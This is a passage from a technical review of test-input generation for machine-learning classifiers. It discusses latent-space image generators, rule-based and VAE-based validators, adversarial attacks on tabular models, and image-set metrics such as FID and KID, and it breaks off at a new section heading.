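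w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁

Here w₀ and w₁ are the latent values of the 5 and the 6. A κ of 1 gives the original 5, and a κ of 0 gives the 6. The latent value has several layers, each with its own κ. The early layers mostly affect shape, while later ones affect texture and colour, so Mimicry can blend the shapes of two objects more than their colours. A search program tries many sets of κ values to find an image for which the two labels are almost equally likely.

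Weiss and colleagues point out that an image on the boundary, like any image that gets a low-confidence answer, may be truly ambiguous, invalid or clear. If it is clear, the boundary is in the wrong place and training on similar images should help. If it could be either a 5 or a 6, neither answer is a mistake.

To generate truly ambiguous digits, Weiss and colleagues did not use the classifier under test. They trained a separate autoencoder for each pair of digits and drew images from the gap between the two groups of latent values. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits can have other digits in that gap. In one that they examined, a straight line from the zeros to the sevens passed through the fours.

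Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, measured what happens as a generator moves further from its starting point. Their generator, LATTE, takes an existing image and moves its latent value towards that of an image from another class, which it would reach in ten steps. More steps changed more of the classifier's predictions, but the gains levelled off after three or four, while the images kept drifting from the originals. On a scale where 0 means that a separate vision network detects no difference, the average drift for MNIST was 0.11 at step three and about 0.29 at step five. They chose three steps as the default.

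Two classifiers disagreed on 2,756 of 10,000 MNIST images from LATTE, compared with 718 from CIT4DNN and 264 from SINVAD. For images of clothing and house numbers, LATTE produced roughly twice as many disagreements as CIT4DNN. Some of these disagreements may not indicate a fault, since two good classifiers might reasonably disagree about an image partway between a 3 and an 8.

Duan and colleagues also tested single classifiers, counting a failure whenever the prediction differed from the one for the original image. They acknowledge that a changed prediction does not prove an error. They used the drift score, not people, to check that images had kept their meaning. Their failure counts are inconsistent. For one MNIST classifier at step three, the paper gives 2,875 in one place and more than 4,300 in another, so the levelling-off is more informative than the totals.

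Weissl and colleagues showed more clearly how much this matters by asking people to check the labels. Their 2026 generator, HyNeA, attaches an extra network to a diffusion model and adjusts it separately for each test image. The adjustments push the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer while keeping the pixels close to the original. In the ImageNet tests, HyNeA made three different classifiers give the chosen wrong answer every time.

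About 20 people then judged whether the original object was still present in a sample of the images. On average, they said yes for 79% of HyNeA's images, compared with 29% of Mimicry's and 46% of those from GIFTbench, a diffusion-based generator by Maryam and colleagues. The participants also found HyNeA's images more realistic. The sample had only 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry and four from GIFTbench, and the researchers had replaced Mimicry's search goals with their own. Still, for most of the Mimicry images, a changed prediction was poor evidence of a mistake.

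HyNeA finds failures that a developer may not expect, but the inputs that cause them may be ones the developer could have thought of. For example, its images can look like ordinary pizzas or teddy bears.

### Pulling latent values towards the average

If rare latent values often give invalid images, a developer can move in the opposite direction. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, added this step to a generator based on Mimicry. They pull each latent value w towards the average latent value w̄:

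w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1, nothing changes. With ψ = 0.6, each latent value keeps 60% of its distance from the average.

For each setting, the researchers collected 25 images that had changed a classifier's prediction. Two assessors judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class, without knowing which setting had produced it. The researchers also measured diversity, meaning how different the valid images looked from one another.

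| Data | Valid at ψ = 1 | Valid at ψ = 0.6 | Diversity at ψ = 1 | Diversity at ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| FashionMNIST | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 0.424 | 0.383 |

The improvement for MNIST is large, but the four extra images for CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. The clothing results had little room to improve. A stronger pull did not always help, since ψ = 0.5 gave only 17 valid digits.

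With the pull, the MNIST generator also produced about twice as many valid failures per starting point. The unmodified generator produced 11 from 504 starting points (2.2%), and ψ = 0.6 produced 20 from 455 (4.4%). This mainly shows that the assessors threw out fewer of the apparent failures. Every image had already changed the classifier's prediction, so making more of them valid automatically raises the rate. The increase doesn't show that the classifier is worse at typical digits.

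Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each starting point, and only as far as necessary. For MNIST, this gave 15 valid failures from just 161 starting points, with a diversity of 0.252, higher than with no pull. For CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference, giving 13 valid failures from 255 starting points compared with 13 from 275.

However, twenty-five digits can look very different from one another without any of them surprising the developer. Pulling latent values towards the average probably removes some of the odd cases that Hitachi's method is meant to find, though the study did not measure this. A moderate pull therefore suits an automatic search for failures, in which nobody looks at every image. A developer who wants new ideas would do better to allow rare values and remove the nonsensical images by hand.

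## Checking records against rules that cannot be broken

Nonsense is harder to spot by eye in a table than in a picture. Anyone can see that a smear is not a digit, but a wrong total in a row of 14 numbers looks much like a right one. But the definitions of a table's columns imply rules, and a program can test thousands of records against those rules in a second.

A validator is a program that automatically accepts or rejects generated cases. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) calls it a "test case filter" and defines it as a function that returns true or false for each case.

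A check against such rules would have flagged one of Hitachi's house records. Record 2, the large house with enormous neighbouring plots, is among the 32 that Sato and colleagues accepted by eye, but it has 6,082 square feet above ground and only 5,788 in total.

### What the rules look like

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts rules for tables into four kinds. Type rules specify whether a field holds a whole number, any number or a category. Boundary rules set a field's lowest and highest values, and relationship rules link fields to one another. Immutability rules list the fields that someone altering a record cannot change, so they apply only to altered records.

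For house sales, a developer might write:

- bedrooms is a whole number and bedrooms ≥ 0
- lot > 0
- above ≤ living
- |living − (above + below)| ≤ τ
- renovated = 0 or renovated ≥ built

Here "living" is the living area, "above" and "below" are the parts above and below ground, and τ is the largest mismatch the developer will accept.

The last rule must allow a renovation year of 0 because the data uses 0 for houses that have never been renovated, as the Center for Spatial Data Science's *KingCounty HouseSales2015* (2020) explains. The average renovation year, counting the zeros, is 84. Since each renovated house contributes a year close to 2000, only about 4% of the houses can have been renovated. A rule that only required the renovation to come after construction would reject the other 96%.

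### An audit of the 32 houses

The sum rule depends on what the three areas mean. OpenML's *house_sales* (2019), which documents the 21,613 sales behind the experiment, defines living area as the interior living space. The other two fields are the interior space above and below ground, so they should add up to the living area. The averages do add up (1,788 + 292 = 2,080 square feet), although errors in individual records could cancel out in an average.

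Here is the sum for 13 of the 32 records, in square feet:

| Record | Living area | Above + below ground | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,468 | 5,673 + 2,783 = 8,456 | 12 |
| 2 | 5,788 | 6,082 + 0 = 6,082 | 294 |
| 3 | 4,751 | 2,282 + 2,473 = 4,755 | 4 |
| 6 | 3,085 | 952 + 2,144 = 3,096 | 11 |
| 11 | 5,477 | 2,266 + 3,230 = 5,496 | 19 |
| 12 | 2,853 | 774 + 2,078 = 2,852 | 1 |
| 13 | 5,716 | 2,747 + 2,969 = 5,716 | 0 |
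| 15 | 2,314 | 2,222 + 91 = 2,313 | 1 |
| 16 | 2,355 | 2,358 + 0 = 2,358 | 3 |
| 22 | 5,186 | 3,267 + 1,905 = 5,172 | 14 |
| 23 | 2,649 | 1,081 + 1,569 = 2,650 | 1 |
| 25 | 7,310 | 5,086 + 2,202 = 7,288 | 22 |
| 32 | 9,023 | 6,295 + 2,719 = 9,014 | 9 |

Only record 13 adds up exactly. The VAE evidently learned that the parts add up to roughly the total, but nothing in its decoder forces the sum to be exact.

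Rounding alone can cause a small mismatch. Sato and colleagues rounded the generated values to whole numbers, which can move each of the three areas by up to half a square foot, or 1.5 square feet in total. Because the rounded areas are whole numbers, areas that matched before rounding can differ by at most 1 square foot afterwards. With τ = 1, four of the 13 records pass and nine fail.

That may be too strict. Record 1 fails by 12 square feet in a house of 8,468. A tolerance of 1% of the living area would allow every record in the table except record 2. If the developer only wants to know how a price model treats large, odd houses, 1% is probably fine. But if a live system takes its total from a program that adds up the parts, the model would never receive a record with even a small mismatch.

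A developer can also measure how badly a record fails. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) does this for loan records by squaring the violation of each of six relationship rules and adding the squares. Without rescaling, the score depends on the units used, so record 1 would score 144 for its missing cupboard, while a house with minus one bedroom would score 1.

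Repairing the record avoids having to choose a tolerance. CAPGD, an attack designed by Simonetto and colleagues, recalculates any field that a formula determines. In record 1, it would change the living area to 8,456 square feet and keep the 6.75 bathrooms and 3.5 floors that made the house interesting. Record 2 would become a consistent record of a 6,082-square-foot house, still surrounded by enormous plots.

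Other errors don't involve such a formula. Record 26 has −1 bedrooms. Record 18 lists 892 square feet above ground in a house with a total area of 795 square feet. At least 12 records, including the otherwise perfect record 13, describe a house on a plot of zero square feet. The house in record 32 sits on about four acres, but the average plot size of its 15 nearest neighbours is zero.

If neighbouring plots must also be larger than zero, at least 22 of the 32 records break a rule when τ = 1. At least 17 still break one when τ is raised to 25 square feet and an excess of up to 25 square feet above ground is also allowed.

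The zero plots account for much of this, and a zero does not always mean "none". mlr3data's *House Sales in King County*, a version of the same data for programmers, replaces zeros in the basement and renovation columns with a marker for missing values. The county's records do not seem to use zero to mean "not recorded" for plots, because the smallest plot in the original data is 520 square feet. If someone still treated zero plots as missing, the count with τ = 1 would fall, but to no less than 11.

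A record can pass every rule and still describe an implausible house. Record 12, for example, is a one-floor house with 774 square feet above ground and 2,078 below. Such a house might exist if it were built into a hillside. A developer could add a rule that a basement may not be larger than the floor above it, but would need to know whether any real houses break that rule.

### Where rules come from

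Definitions are the safest source of rules because a record that contradicts them is wrong whatever the world is like. But a definition from one system does not always apply in another. Shoreline Fire's *Square Footage Calculation Guide* (2023) explains how a fire department in the same county charges property owners by floor area. The department uses the county assessor's data, but its total includes garages, unfinished basements, covered decks and larger outbuildings. For a house with 1,500 square feet above ground, 500 below and a 400-square-foot garage, the department's correct total is 2,400 square feet, but the sum rule from the sales data would reject that record.

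Experts can supply rules that the definitions leave out. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, counted 14 studies whose researchers used knowledge of the field to write rules by hand. It warns that incomplete or badly specified rules can let invalid records through or exclude too many valid ones.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) collects five datasets with between 7 and 360 such rules each. In the web address data, a hostname cannot be longer than the address that contains it, and an address containing "http" must also contain a slash. The network traffic rules cap packets at 1,500 bytes, which is the usual limit, but some data centres use "jumbo" packets of about 9,000 bytes. A developer should therefore check which network the system will monitor before borrowing this rule.

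Where nobody has written rules down, a program can look for patterns that hold throughout the existing data. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes a procedure for this. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes another, CaFA, which finds "denial constraints", statements that certain values never occur together. A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions hold, then checks each altered record, and CaFA adjusts some fields of any that fail.

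Mining rules from data takes little effort, but the rules treat anything missing from the data as impossible. For its loan data, TabularBench sets each field's limits at the lowest and highest values in the training set. The same method applied to the house sales would limit construction years to 1900–2015 and reject records 5 and 23, which list 1895 and 1899, although Seattle still has houses from the 1890s. It would also allow anywhere from 0 to 33 bedrooms, because one sale lists 33, possibly a mistyped 3.

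Copying limits from a faulty summary can make a check worse. OpenML's summary gives the highest longitude in the data as 0, which at Seattle's latitude is in western France. The standard deviation on the same page is too small for even one house to be there, so the mistake is probably in the summary. A program that used the limits on that page would accept a house in France and reject the house from 1895.

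Rules about combinations of values are a bigger problem for anyone looking for surprising records. No house in the data resembled record 1 in both bathrooms and floors, so a mining program could infer a rule that no house has at least 6.5 bathrooms and at least 3.5 floors. Record 1 would then fail the check because of the same combination that made it a candidate for unsupposable data.

More data makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a combination occurs in a share p of all houses, the chance that a random sample of n houses contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. In a sample of 21,613 sales, a feature found in one house in 7,200 therefore has about a 5% chance of being absent. A program that examines thousands of combinations will wrongly flag some of these rare houses as violations. It therefore makes sense to reject records automatically only if they break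 rules that follow from definitions or well-established facts, and to have a person check those that break mined rules.

### Attacks that ignore the rules

Much of the evidence on rule-breaking comes from security research. In an adversarial attack, a program makes small changes to an input until a classifier changes its answer. Researchers developed most of these attacks for images, where a program can nudge each pixel separately. Nudging the fields of a loan application separately soon produces a contradiction, because a formula fixes the monthly instalment:

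instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

L is the loan amount, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack raises the loan to $11,000, it must also raise the instalment to $365.36. Almost any other instalment would break the rule.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks produce records that break the rules. On three financial datasets with rules, one attack altered records using a neural network's gradients, which show how a change to each field affects the answer. Between 99.9% and 100% of the altered records broke at least one rule. An attack that used only the model's answers broke rules less often, but still in 56% to 99% of records across three types of model.

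Discarding invalid records after an attack can make a network look much harder to fool than it is. On the loan data, this left an average of 3.7 valid records per run that changed the network's prediction. The researchers then built the rules into the attack, so that the program changed only fields a borrower could influence and recalculated the instalment after each step. With the same limit on the size of the changes, it found an average of 2,832.3 such records per run.

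The filter had therefore measured how often the attack failed to produce valid loans. Filtering also changed which model looked best. On a dataset of online payments, the neural network scored highest of the three models under attack before filtering and lowest afterwards.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, found a similar result for a program that detects network intrusions. Its records store a category, such as the state of a connection, as a row of columns in which one column holds 1 and the rest hold 0. An attack designed for images changed 81.8% of the program's predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in those columns. When the researchers rounded the results and set the largest value in each category to 1 and the rest to 0, the attack changed 42.9% of predictions.

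The researchers also calculated an adjusted rate of 0.12% for the unrestricted attack. Their tool, AURORA, compares the typical size of the changes with a threshold, and here it multiplied the unadjusted rate of 81.8% by about 0.0014. The low result indicates that the attack was unrealistic. It is neither a count of valid records nor the program's true failure rate. Another method, for which the researchers had specified the categories and permitted changes in advance, produced realistic records and changed 89.2% of the predictions.

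Simonetto and colleagues count an attack as failed if it produces an invalid record, which is reasonable only if the attack is good at finding valid ones. In their earlier tests on botnet data, which has 360 rules, a detector called TabNet kept its full accuracy of 96.1% against CAPGD, even though that attack takes rules into account. In TabularBench, they added a slower search that tries many variations of each record, and TabNet's accuracy on the attacked records fell to zero. The first test alone would have made the detector seem very robust.

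Generators that don't look for failures have the same problem. The literature review cites a finding that up to 99% of the records from generative models broke rules. Building the rules into the generator is usually better, for example by generating the areas above and below ground and adding them to get the total.

Immutability rules need more care. On the payments data, Zeng and colleagues found 93.7 valid successes per run when they repaired the categories during the attack, but only 4.3 when they also froze the fields a fraudster could not change. The second figure better reflects what a fraudster could do. But a record that no fraudster could create may still come from a legitimate payment, so a developer looking for ordinary mistakes should not discard it just because it breaks an immutability rule.

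### Impossible houses and possible records

A record can list a house as having minus one bedroom, which is impossible. Someone may have hit the minus key by accident, or a program may have subtracted one from a field that already held zero.

Official property records contain mistakes too. King County, which includes Seattle, offers tax refunds for a "manifest error" in the description of a property, such as the wrong square footage for a house or lot. Owners can claim for up to six years. Shoreline Fire calculates its charge from the county's figures, so a mistake in them can also make the fire charge wrong.

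Whether record 26 is unreal therefore depends on what the developer is testing. If it is the price model alone, the record has no correct answer, because a house with −1 bedrooms has no price. If it is the whole system, including the form where an estate agent types in the details, the record is an ordinary test case, and the correct response is to refuse it and ask for the number of bedrooms again.

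Zeng and colleagues and TabularBench both justify excluding invalid records partly on the grounds that a live system can reject them before they reach the model. That is true only if the system has such a check and the check works. The records that a developer excludes from the model's test are useful for testing the check.

The check should also report the problem rather than silently correct it. Zeng and colleagues tried a defence that pulls any number more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. Against attacks that obeyed the rules, it made no difference on the loan data and lowered the model's scores on the other two datasets. In the house sales data, the number of bedrooms has an average of about 3 and a standard deviation of about 1, so the limits would be roughly 0 and 6. A system using this defence would treat −1 bedrooms as 0 and a real nine-bedroom house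 as having six, and return a price for both without any warning.

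## Checking cases with a model of the training data

Developers can write a rule that a house's living area must equal the sum of its parts, but they can't write rules for which arrangements of 784 pixels make a readable 5. For images, they therefore often use a validator that has learned what the training data looks like. It scores how closely each generated image resembles that data and rejects images whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

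Two well-known validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, train a VAE on the data used to train the system under test. They differ in how they score an image and set the threshold.

### DAIV: a threshold set against unrelated pictures

Dola and colleagues developed the method that later papers call distribution-aware input validation (DAIV). Its decoder predicts each pixel's likely brightness and how much that brightness might vary. The score, called the reconstruction probability, measures how likely the actual image is under these predictions.

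Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the decoder predicts 0.9 with a spread of 0.1 for a pixel in the middle of a pen stroke. On a bell curve, a brightness of 0.4 is about 160,000 times less likely than 0.8. At the edge of the stroke, where handwriting varies more, the decoder might predict the same brightness with a spread of 0.5, and 0.4 would be only 1.6 times less likely than 0.8. The validator multiplies the likelihoods for all the pixels, so a mismatch lowers the result sharply only where the predicted spread is small.

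To set the threshold, the developer needs a second dataset of same-sized pictures of unrelated things. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing for the digit validator, and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 for a house-number validator. For each validator, they scored test images from both datasets, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which balances the mistake of accepting unrelated images against that of rejecting relevant ones.

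For house numbers, the best threshold wrongly rejected 2.4% of 26,032 house numbers and wrongly accepted 6.19% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The validator therefore rejected about 625 house numbers and 9,381 CIFAR-10 pictures. Precision is the share of rejected pictures that were foreign, or 9,381 / 10,006 = 93.8%. Recall is the share of foreign pictures that the validator rejected, which is also 93.8%. The F-measure combines them:

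F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.94

The F-measure for digits was 0.99, but telling a digit from a pair of trousers is easy. A developer checking generated digits needs to tell a messy 5 from a scribble, and a threshold chosen to separate digits from trousers may be wrong for that task.

### SelfOracle: a threshold set by a false-alarm rate

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a monitor for a car that steers by camera. It does not need a second dataset. If the view becomes too unfamiliar, the monitor raises an alarm so that a human or a backup system can take over. Other researchers later used SelfOracle to filter test cases.

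The score is the reconstruction error, calculated as the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. Stocco and colleagues assume that the error in each pixel roughly follows a bell curve around zero. Squaring and adding many such errors gives a lopsided curve that is never negative, which they approximate with a Gamma distribution:

f(x) = (β^α / Γ(α)) × x^(α−1) × e^(−βx)

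Here x is the reconstruction error of an image, α sets the shape of the curve and β sets its scale. Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total area 1. The program calculates the errors for the training images and finds the α and β that fit them best.

The developer then chooses a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary images that the validator may wrongly reject. The threshold is the error value with that share of the curve's area to its right. In one example, Stocco and colleagues found α = 15 and β = 392, which gives an average error of 15 / 392, or about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065. A rate of 5% lowers it to 0.056, and a rate of 0.01% raises it to 0.086.

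Very low rates depend on the far end of the curve, where there are few images to check the fit against. In a training set of 60,000 images, 0.01% is only six.

The two validators can give very different results. Riccio and Tonella ran both on 100 altered images of house numbers from one generator, with SelfOracle's false-alarm rate set to 0.01%. SelfOracle accepted 99 and DAIV accepted 51. DAIV scored the other 49 as more like CIFAR-10 pictures than house numbers. It might have accepted more or fewer with a different dataset in place of CIFAR-10.

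### How many generated tests a validator rejects

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check tests from three generators. DeepXplore changes an image's brightness, covers a patch of it or adds small squares until several networks classify it differently. DLFuzz adds noise, and DeepConcolic computes changes that will activate chosen parts of the network. All three are also designed to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible. The researchers ran the generators on eight networks, four that read handwritten digits and four that read house numbers.

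On average, DAIV rejected 42% of the tests. Dola and colleagues call these tests invalid, by which they mean only that the tests do not resemble the training data.

A developer could not use the 42% average to predict how many usable tests a particular generator will produce, because rejection rates varied widely. For all four of the digit networks, DAIV rejected more than 90% of the images in which DeepXplore had covered a patch, but less than 1% of those where DeepXplore had added squares. It rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's images for three of the networks and less than 1% for the fourth. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic.

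The researchers repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a model that calculates a probability for each image directly. It separated digits from clothing as well as the VAE did, with an F-measure of 0.99. But it rejected all of DLFuzz's digit images, including those for the fourth network, nearly all of which the VAE had accepted. For house numbers, it rejected more than 60% of DLFuzz's images, whereas the VAE had rejected 9% to 20%.

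Two validators can agree almost perfectly on easy pictures but disagree about generated ones. Dola and colleagues conclude that the number of invalid tests depends on the model used to count them. Anyone who reports that 42% of tests were invalid should name that model.

### Coverage that rejected tests can raise

Programmers often measure how thorough a test suite is by its coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests run. For neural networks, researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level on at least one test. DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic all use it to guide testing.

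In ordinary software, an invalid input usually runs only the code that checks inputs and reports errors, so it cannot make the main logic look well tested. A neural network has no such code, so a scribble passes through the same neurons as a digit and can activate ones that digits leave inactive.

Dola and colleagues give an example from LeNet-1, a digit reader with 52 neurons. DeepXplore's first 100 accepted tests activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Its first 100 rejected tests activated 35, but not all the same ones. Together, the 200 tests activated 42 neurons, a coverage of 0.808. A team rewarded for coverage would therefore score higher by keeping the rejected tests.

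With DLFuzz, one network's coverage was 0.462 with or without the rejected tests. But across all the networks, generators and four coverage measures, the rejected tests covered at least as much as the accepted ones 72% of the time. A quarter of the time, they raised total coverage by more than 10%.

The LeNet-1 comparison also doubles the number of tests, so another 100 accepted tests might also have activated some of the extra neurons. Some of the rejected tests may have been readable, since Riccio and Tonella later found that people could read many of the altered digits that DAIV rejects. If a strange but readable digit activates a new neuron, that neuron should count toward coverage.

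The example does show that a developer cannot use coverage to judge whether a new test is any good. Arif and colleagues add that higher coverage does not necessarily mean finding more errors, and that trying to increase it often produces less natural inputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### Generating only cases the validator accepts

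Instead of discarding rejected tests afterwards, a developer can build the validator into the generator. Dola and colleagues did this with DeepXplore, which repeatedly changes an image in whatever direction most increases a goal. They added the reconstruction probability to that goal:

new goal = DeepXplore's goal + λ × reconstruction probability

The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours images that resemble the training data. The researchers tried a range of weights and kept the best. After each change, the program checks whether the image causes a wrong prediction and whether its reconstruction probability reaches the threshold. If both are true, it saves the image and moves on to the next starting image. Otherwise, it tries again, up to 30 times.

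The researchers compared this combined method with the original DeepXplore followed by a filter, using 200 starting images for each network. The combined method produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests for the digit networks and 1.6 times as many for the house-number networks. For LeNet-1, it produced 29 accepted tests, compared with one for the original. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

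The result shows that searching with the validator is more efficient than filtering afterwards, but not that the tests are better, because the VAE that guided the search was also used to judge the results, and the researchers did not ask people to look at them. A search for high scores may also find images that score well because of the validator's mistakes. A developer who uses this method should check a sample of the images with a different validator, or by eye.

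### Surprising and impossible inputs can look equally foreign

All these methods treat unfamiliar inputs as suspect. But surprising inputs and impossible ones can both be unlike the training data, so a low similarity score is not enough to distinguish them.

Sato and colleagues generated a zero with rabbit's ears. A VAE trained on MNIST would probably rebuild it without the ears, giving a large reconstruction error. A smear would get a large error too. For example, the errors might be 0.07 for the eared zero, 0.08 for the smear and 0.09 for the zero with a sharp point. A threshold of 0.085 would then keep the smear and reject the pointed zero, while 0.075 would reject both. No threshold would reject the smear and keep both zeros.

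A stricter threshold makes this worse, because it next removes the least familiar of the remaining images. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, SelfOracle would also reject about 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, although all of them are real handwriting. The rejected images would tend to be the oddest ones, which are the most useful to someone looking for surprises.

SelfOracle's driving experiments show how much a filter could remove. Stocco and colleagues trained it on simulated laps in normal conditions, then tested it on laps with darkness, rain, snow and fog. They divided the driving into stretches of about three seconds. For one steering network, 196 of these stretches came shortly before the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle raised an alarm in 149 of them when it used a VAE and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

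This is a good result for a monitor. But a developer who used the same threshold to filter out implausible test images would have flagged about three-quarters of the stretches that led to an accident. Rain at night is a normal driving condition, even though it looks unlike a sunny training lap.

In the unfamiliar conditions, SelfOracle also raised 304 alarms that were not followed by an accident, so only about a third of its alarms were correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raised fewer false alarms but caught only 107 of the 196 stretches.

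It makes more sense to filter out unfamiliar inputs if the finished system will reject them too. Dola and colleagues suggest placing the validator in front of the deployed network, so that the system returns an error instead of a guess when an input is too unfamiliar. The network's tests can then leave out whatever the validator rejects, but the validator needs its own tests on a much wider range of inputs. Rejecting an input also has to be safe, as it is when a letter-sorting program passes an unreadable envelope to a clerk. It would not be safe for a car travelling at 70 mph to just return an error when it starts to snow.

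### Why foreign data can score well

Validators can also make the opposite mistake and give high scores to data unlike anything in the training set. Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles can assign higher probabilities to house numbers than to those images. They chose MNIST and house numbers for their experiments because models trained on those datasets did not have this problem, so their results come from favourable conditions.

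Foreign data can score highly because the point of highest probability density can lie outside the region where most of the data falls. In a 100-dimensional bell curve where each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the density is highest where every coordinate is 0. But a typical draw lies about 10 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Draws almost never land near the centre because there is so little space there compared with the space further out, yet a validator that scored cases by density alone would give the centre its highest score.

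Similarly, an image model may give a plain, smooth image a high probability even if it has never seen one like it, because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. House numbers often consist of a few flat areas of colour, whereas photographs of dogs and lorries have more varied detail. This probably explains at least part of the effect. A developer could also reject images that score higher than almost all the training data, but images unlike the training data would still get through if their scores were ordinary.

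Reconstruction error has a related weakness. A VAE trained on varied photographs can rebuild almost anything. In Riccio and Tonella's study, DAIV and SelfOracle accepted every ImageNet picture from all four generators, including the incoherent patchworks. But when another generator redrew house numbers as black-and-white outlines, DAIV accepted none of the 100 images and SelfOracle accepted one. The validators were sensitive to colour and texture, which matter little to someone reading a number.

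In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) argue that such validators mostly detect whether an input is in-distribution, while people judge what the picture shows. Other validators may narrow this gap by comparing features instead of pixels. One of them, DeepSVDD, trains a network to map ordinary inputs into the smallest possible sphere in a learned feature space, and rejects any input that lands outside. These features can capture more of an object's overall form, but DeepSVDD can still accept nonsense and reject surprising but possible inputs.

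### Scoring whole sets of images

Developers can also score a whole batch of images at once. The most common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a batch with a reference set of real images. A network trained to recognise photographs turns every image into a list of features. FID then compares the averages of the two sets and how their features vary:

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

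Here m₁ and m₂ are the lists of feature averages. C₁ and C₂ are tables of how the features vary together, and tr adds the numbers on a table's diagonal. With one feature, the formula becomes (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Identical sets score 0, and higher scores are worse.

The kernel inception distance (KID) uses the same kind of features but compares images in pairs. It adds the average similarity between images in one set to the same average for the other set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between images from different sets. Arif and colleagues chose KID because it remains reliable when they score only part of a dataset.

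Weissl and colleagues tested FID against people's judgements of their generator, HyNeA, to see whether FID could replace such ratings when choosing HyNeA's learning rate. This rate sets how fast HyNeA changes an image, and high rates are quick but damage the picture. On a scale from 0 (very unrealistic) to 1 (perfectly realistic), people had rated HyNeA's images at 0.75 on average, compared with 0.39 for images from Mimicry and 0.44 for those from GIFTbench.

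They tried nine settings with 20 ImageNet pictures each and had people rate the results. The settings ranked similarly by FID and by realism ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With nine settings, that correlation still allows some to differ by two or three places between the two rankings.

The settings ranged from almost no visible damage to obvious damage, which makes it easier for FID and human ratings to agree. Twenty pictures are also very few for FID, which has to estimate how a large number of features vary together. Weissl and colleagues still used FID in place of human ratings for faces and street scenes, where they had not checked whether the two agree.

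Arif and colleagues got a less encouraging result with KID. They gave one score to each combination of alterations, such as a certain amount of blur with a certain brightness. For one dataset, combinations with a KID of up to about 0.06 generally looked acceptable. One picture seemed fine when altered with a combination that scored 0.043, but not with one that scored 0.088. In another dataset, however, KID was equal for identifiable and unidentifiable pictures, as mentioned earlier.

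Their tool, TestifAI, lets a developer exclude all combinations above a chosen KID. It can also predict the KID of combinations of three or four alterations from measurements of one or two. For some datasets, these predictions were off by about 0.1 on average, which is more than the 0.06 limit itself. The scale of the scores may differ between datasets, but a developer should compare the error with the limit before relying on a prediction.

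### Can both findings be right?

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if FID and KID describe sets of pictures rather than single pictures. Weissl and colleagues compared the average realism of one batch with that of another. Arif and colleagues looked at individual pictures, but each was given the score of its whole group. The same blur may leave a lorry that fills the frame easy to recognise and turn a distant bird into a dot, but both pictures get the same KID.

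Averaging also hides variation. The ratings of HyNeA's images had a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the ratings of individual pictures vary that much, independently of each other, the average of 20 has a standard deviation of only 0.24 / √20, or about 0.05. A measure can therefore rank the batches well even if it is unreliable for individual pictures.

Two batches of images can even have the same FID but different numbers of images that people cannot recognise. Suppose there is only one feature, the reference images have values of −1 and 1, and people cannot recognise an image whose value is more than 1.5 from zero. A batch with values of 0 and 2 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so its FID is 1. A batch with values of −2 and 2 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so its FID is also 1. People can recognise one image in the first batch and neither in the second.

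This explanation fits both findings, but neither study tested it. The studies also used different measures and kinds of alteration. Weissl and colleagues asked how realistic the pictures looked, whereas Arif and colleagues considered whether the object was identifiable. A picture can look realistic without showing an identifiable object, or the reverse. KID may also be a poor guide to recognisability even for whole sets. Researchers could test this by asking people to identify the objects in many pictures from each combination, then comparing KID with the share they identified.

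Until someone does this, FID and KID are better suited to choosing a generator's settings than to accepting or rejecting single cases. Even when used to choose settings, they give better scores to images that resemble the training data. A batch of readable zeros with rabbit's ears would probably score worse than a batch of ordinary zeros, and a generator that copied its training images would score almost perfectly.

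## Asking people, and how often validators agree with them

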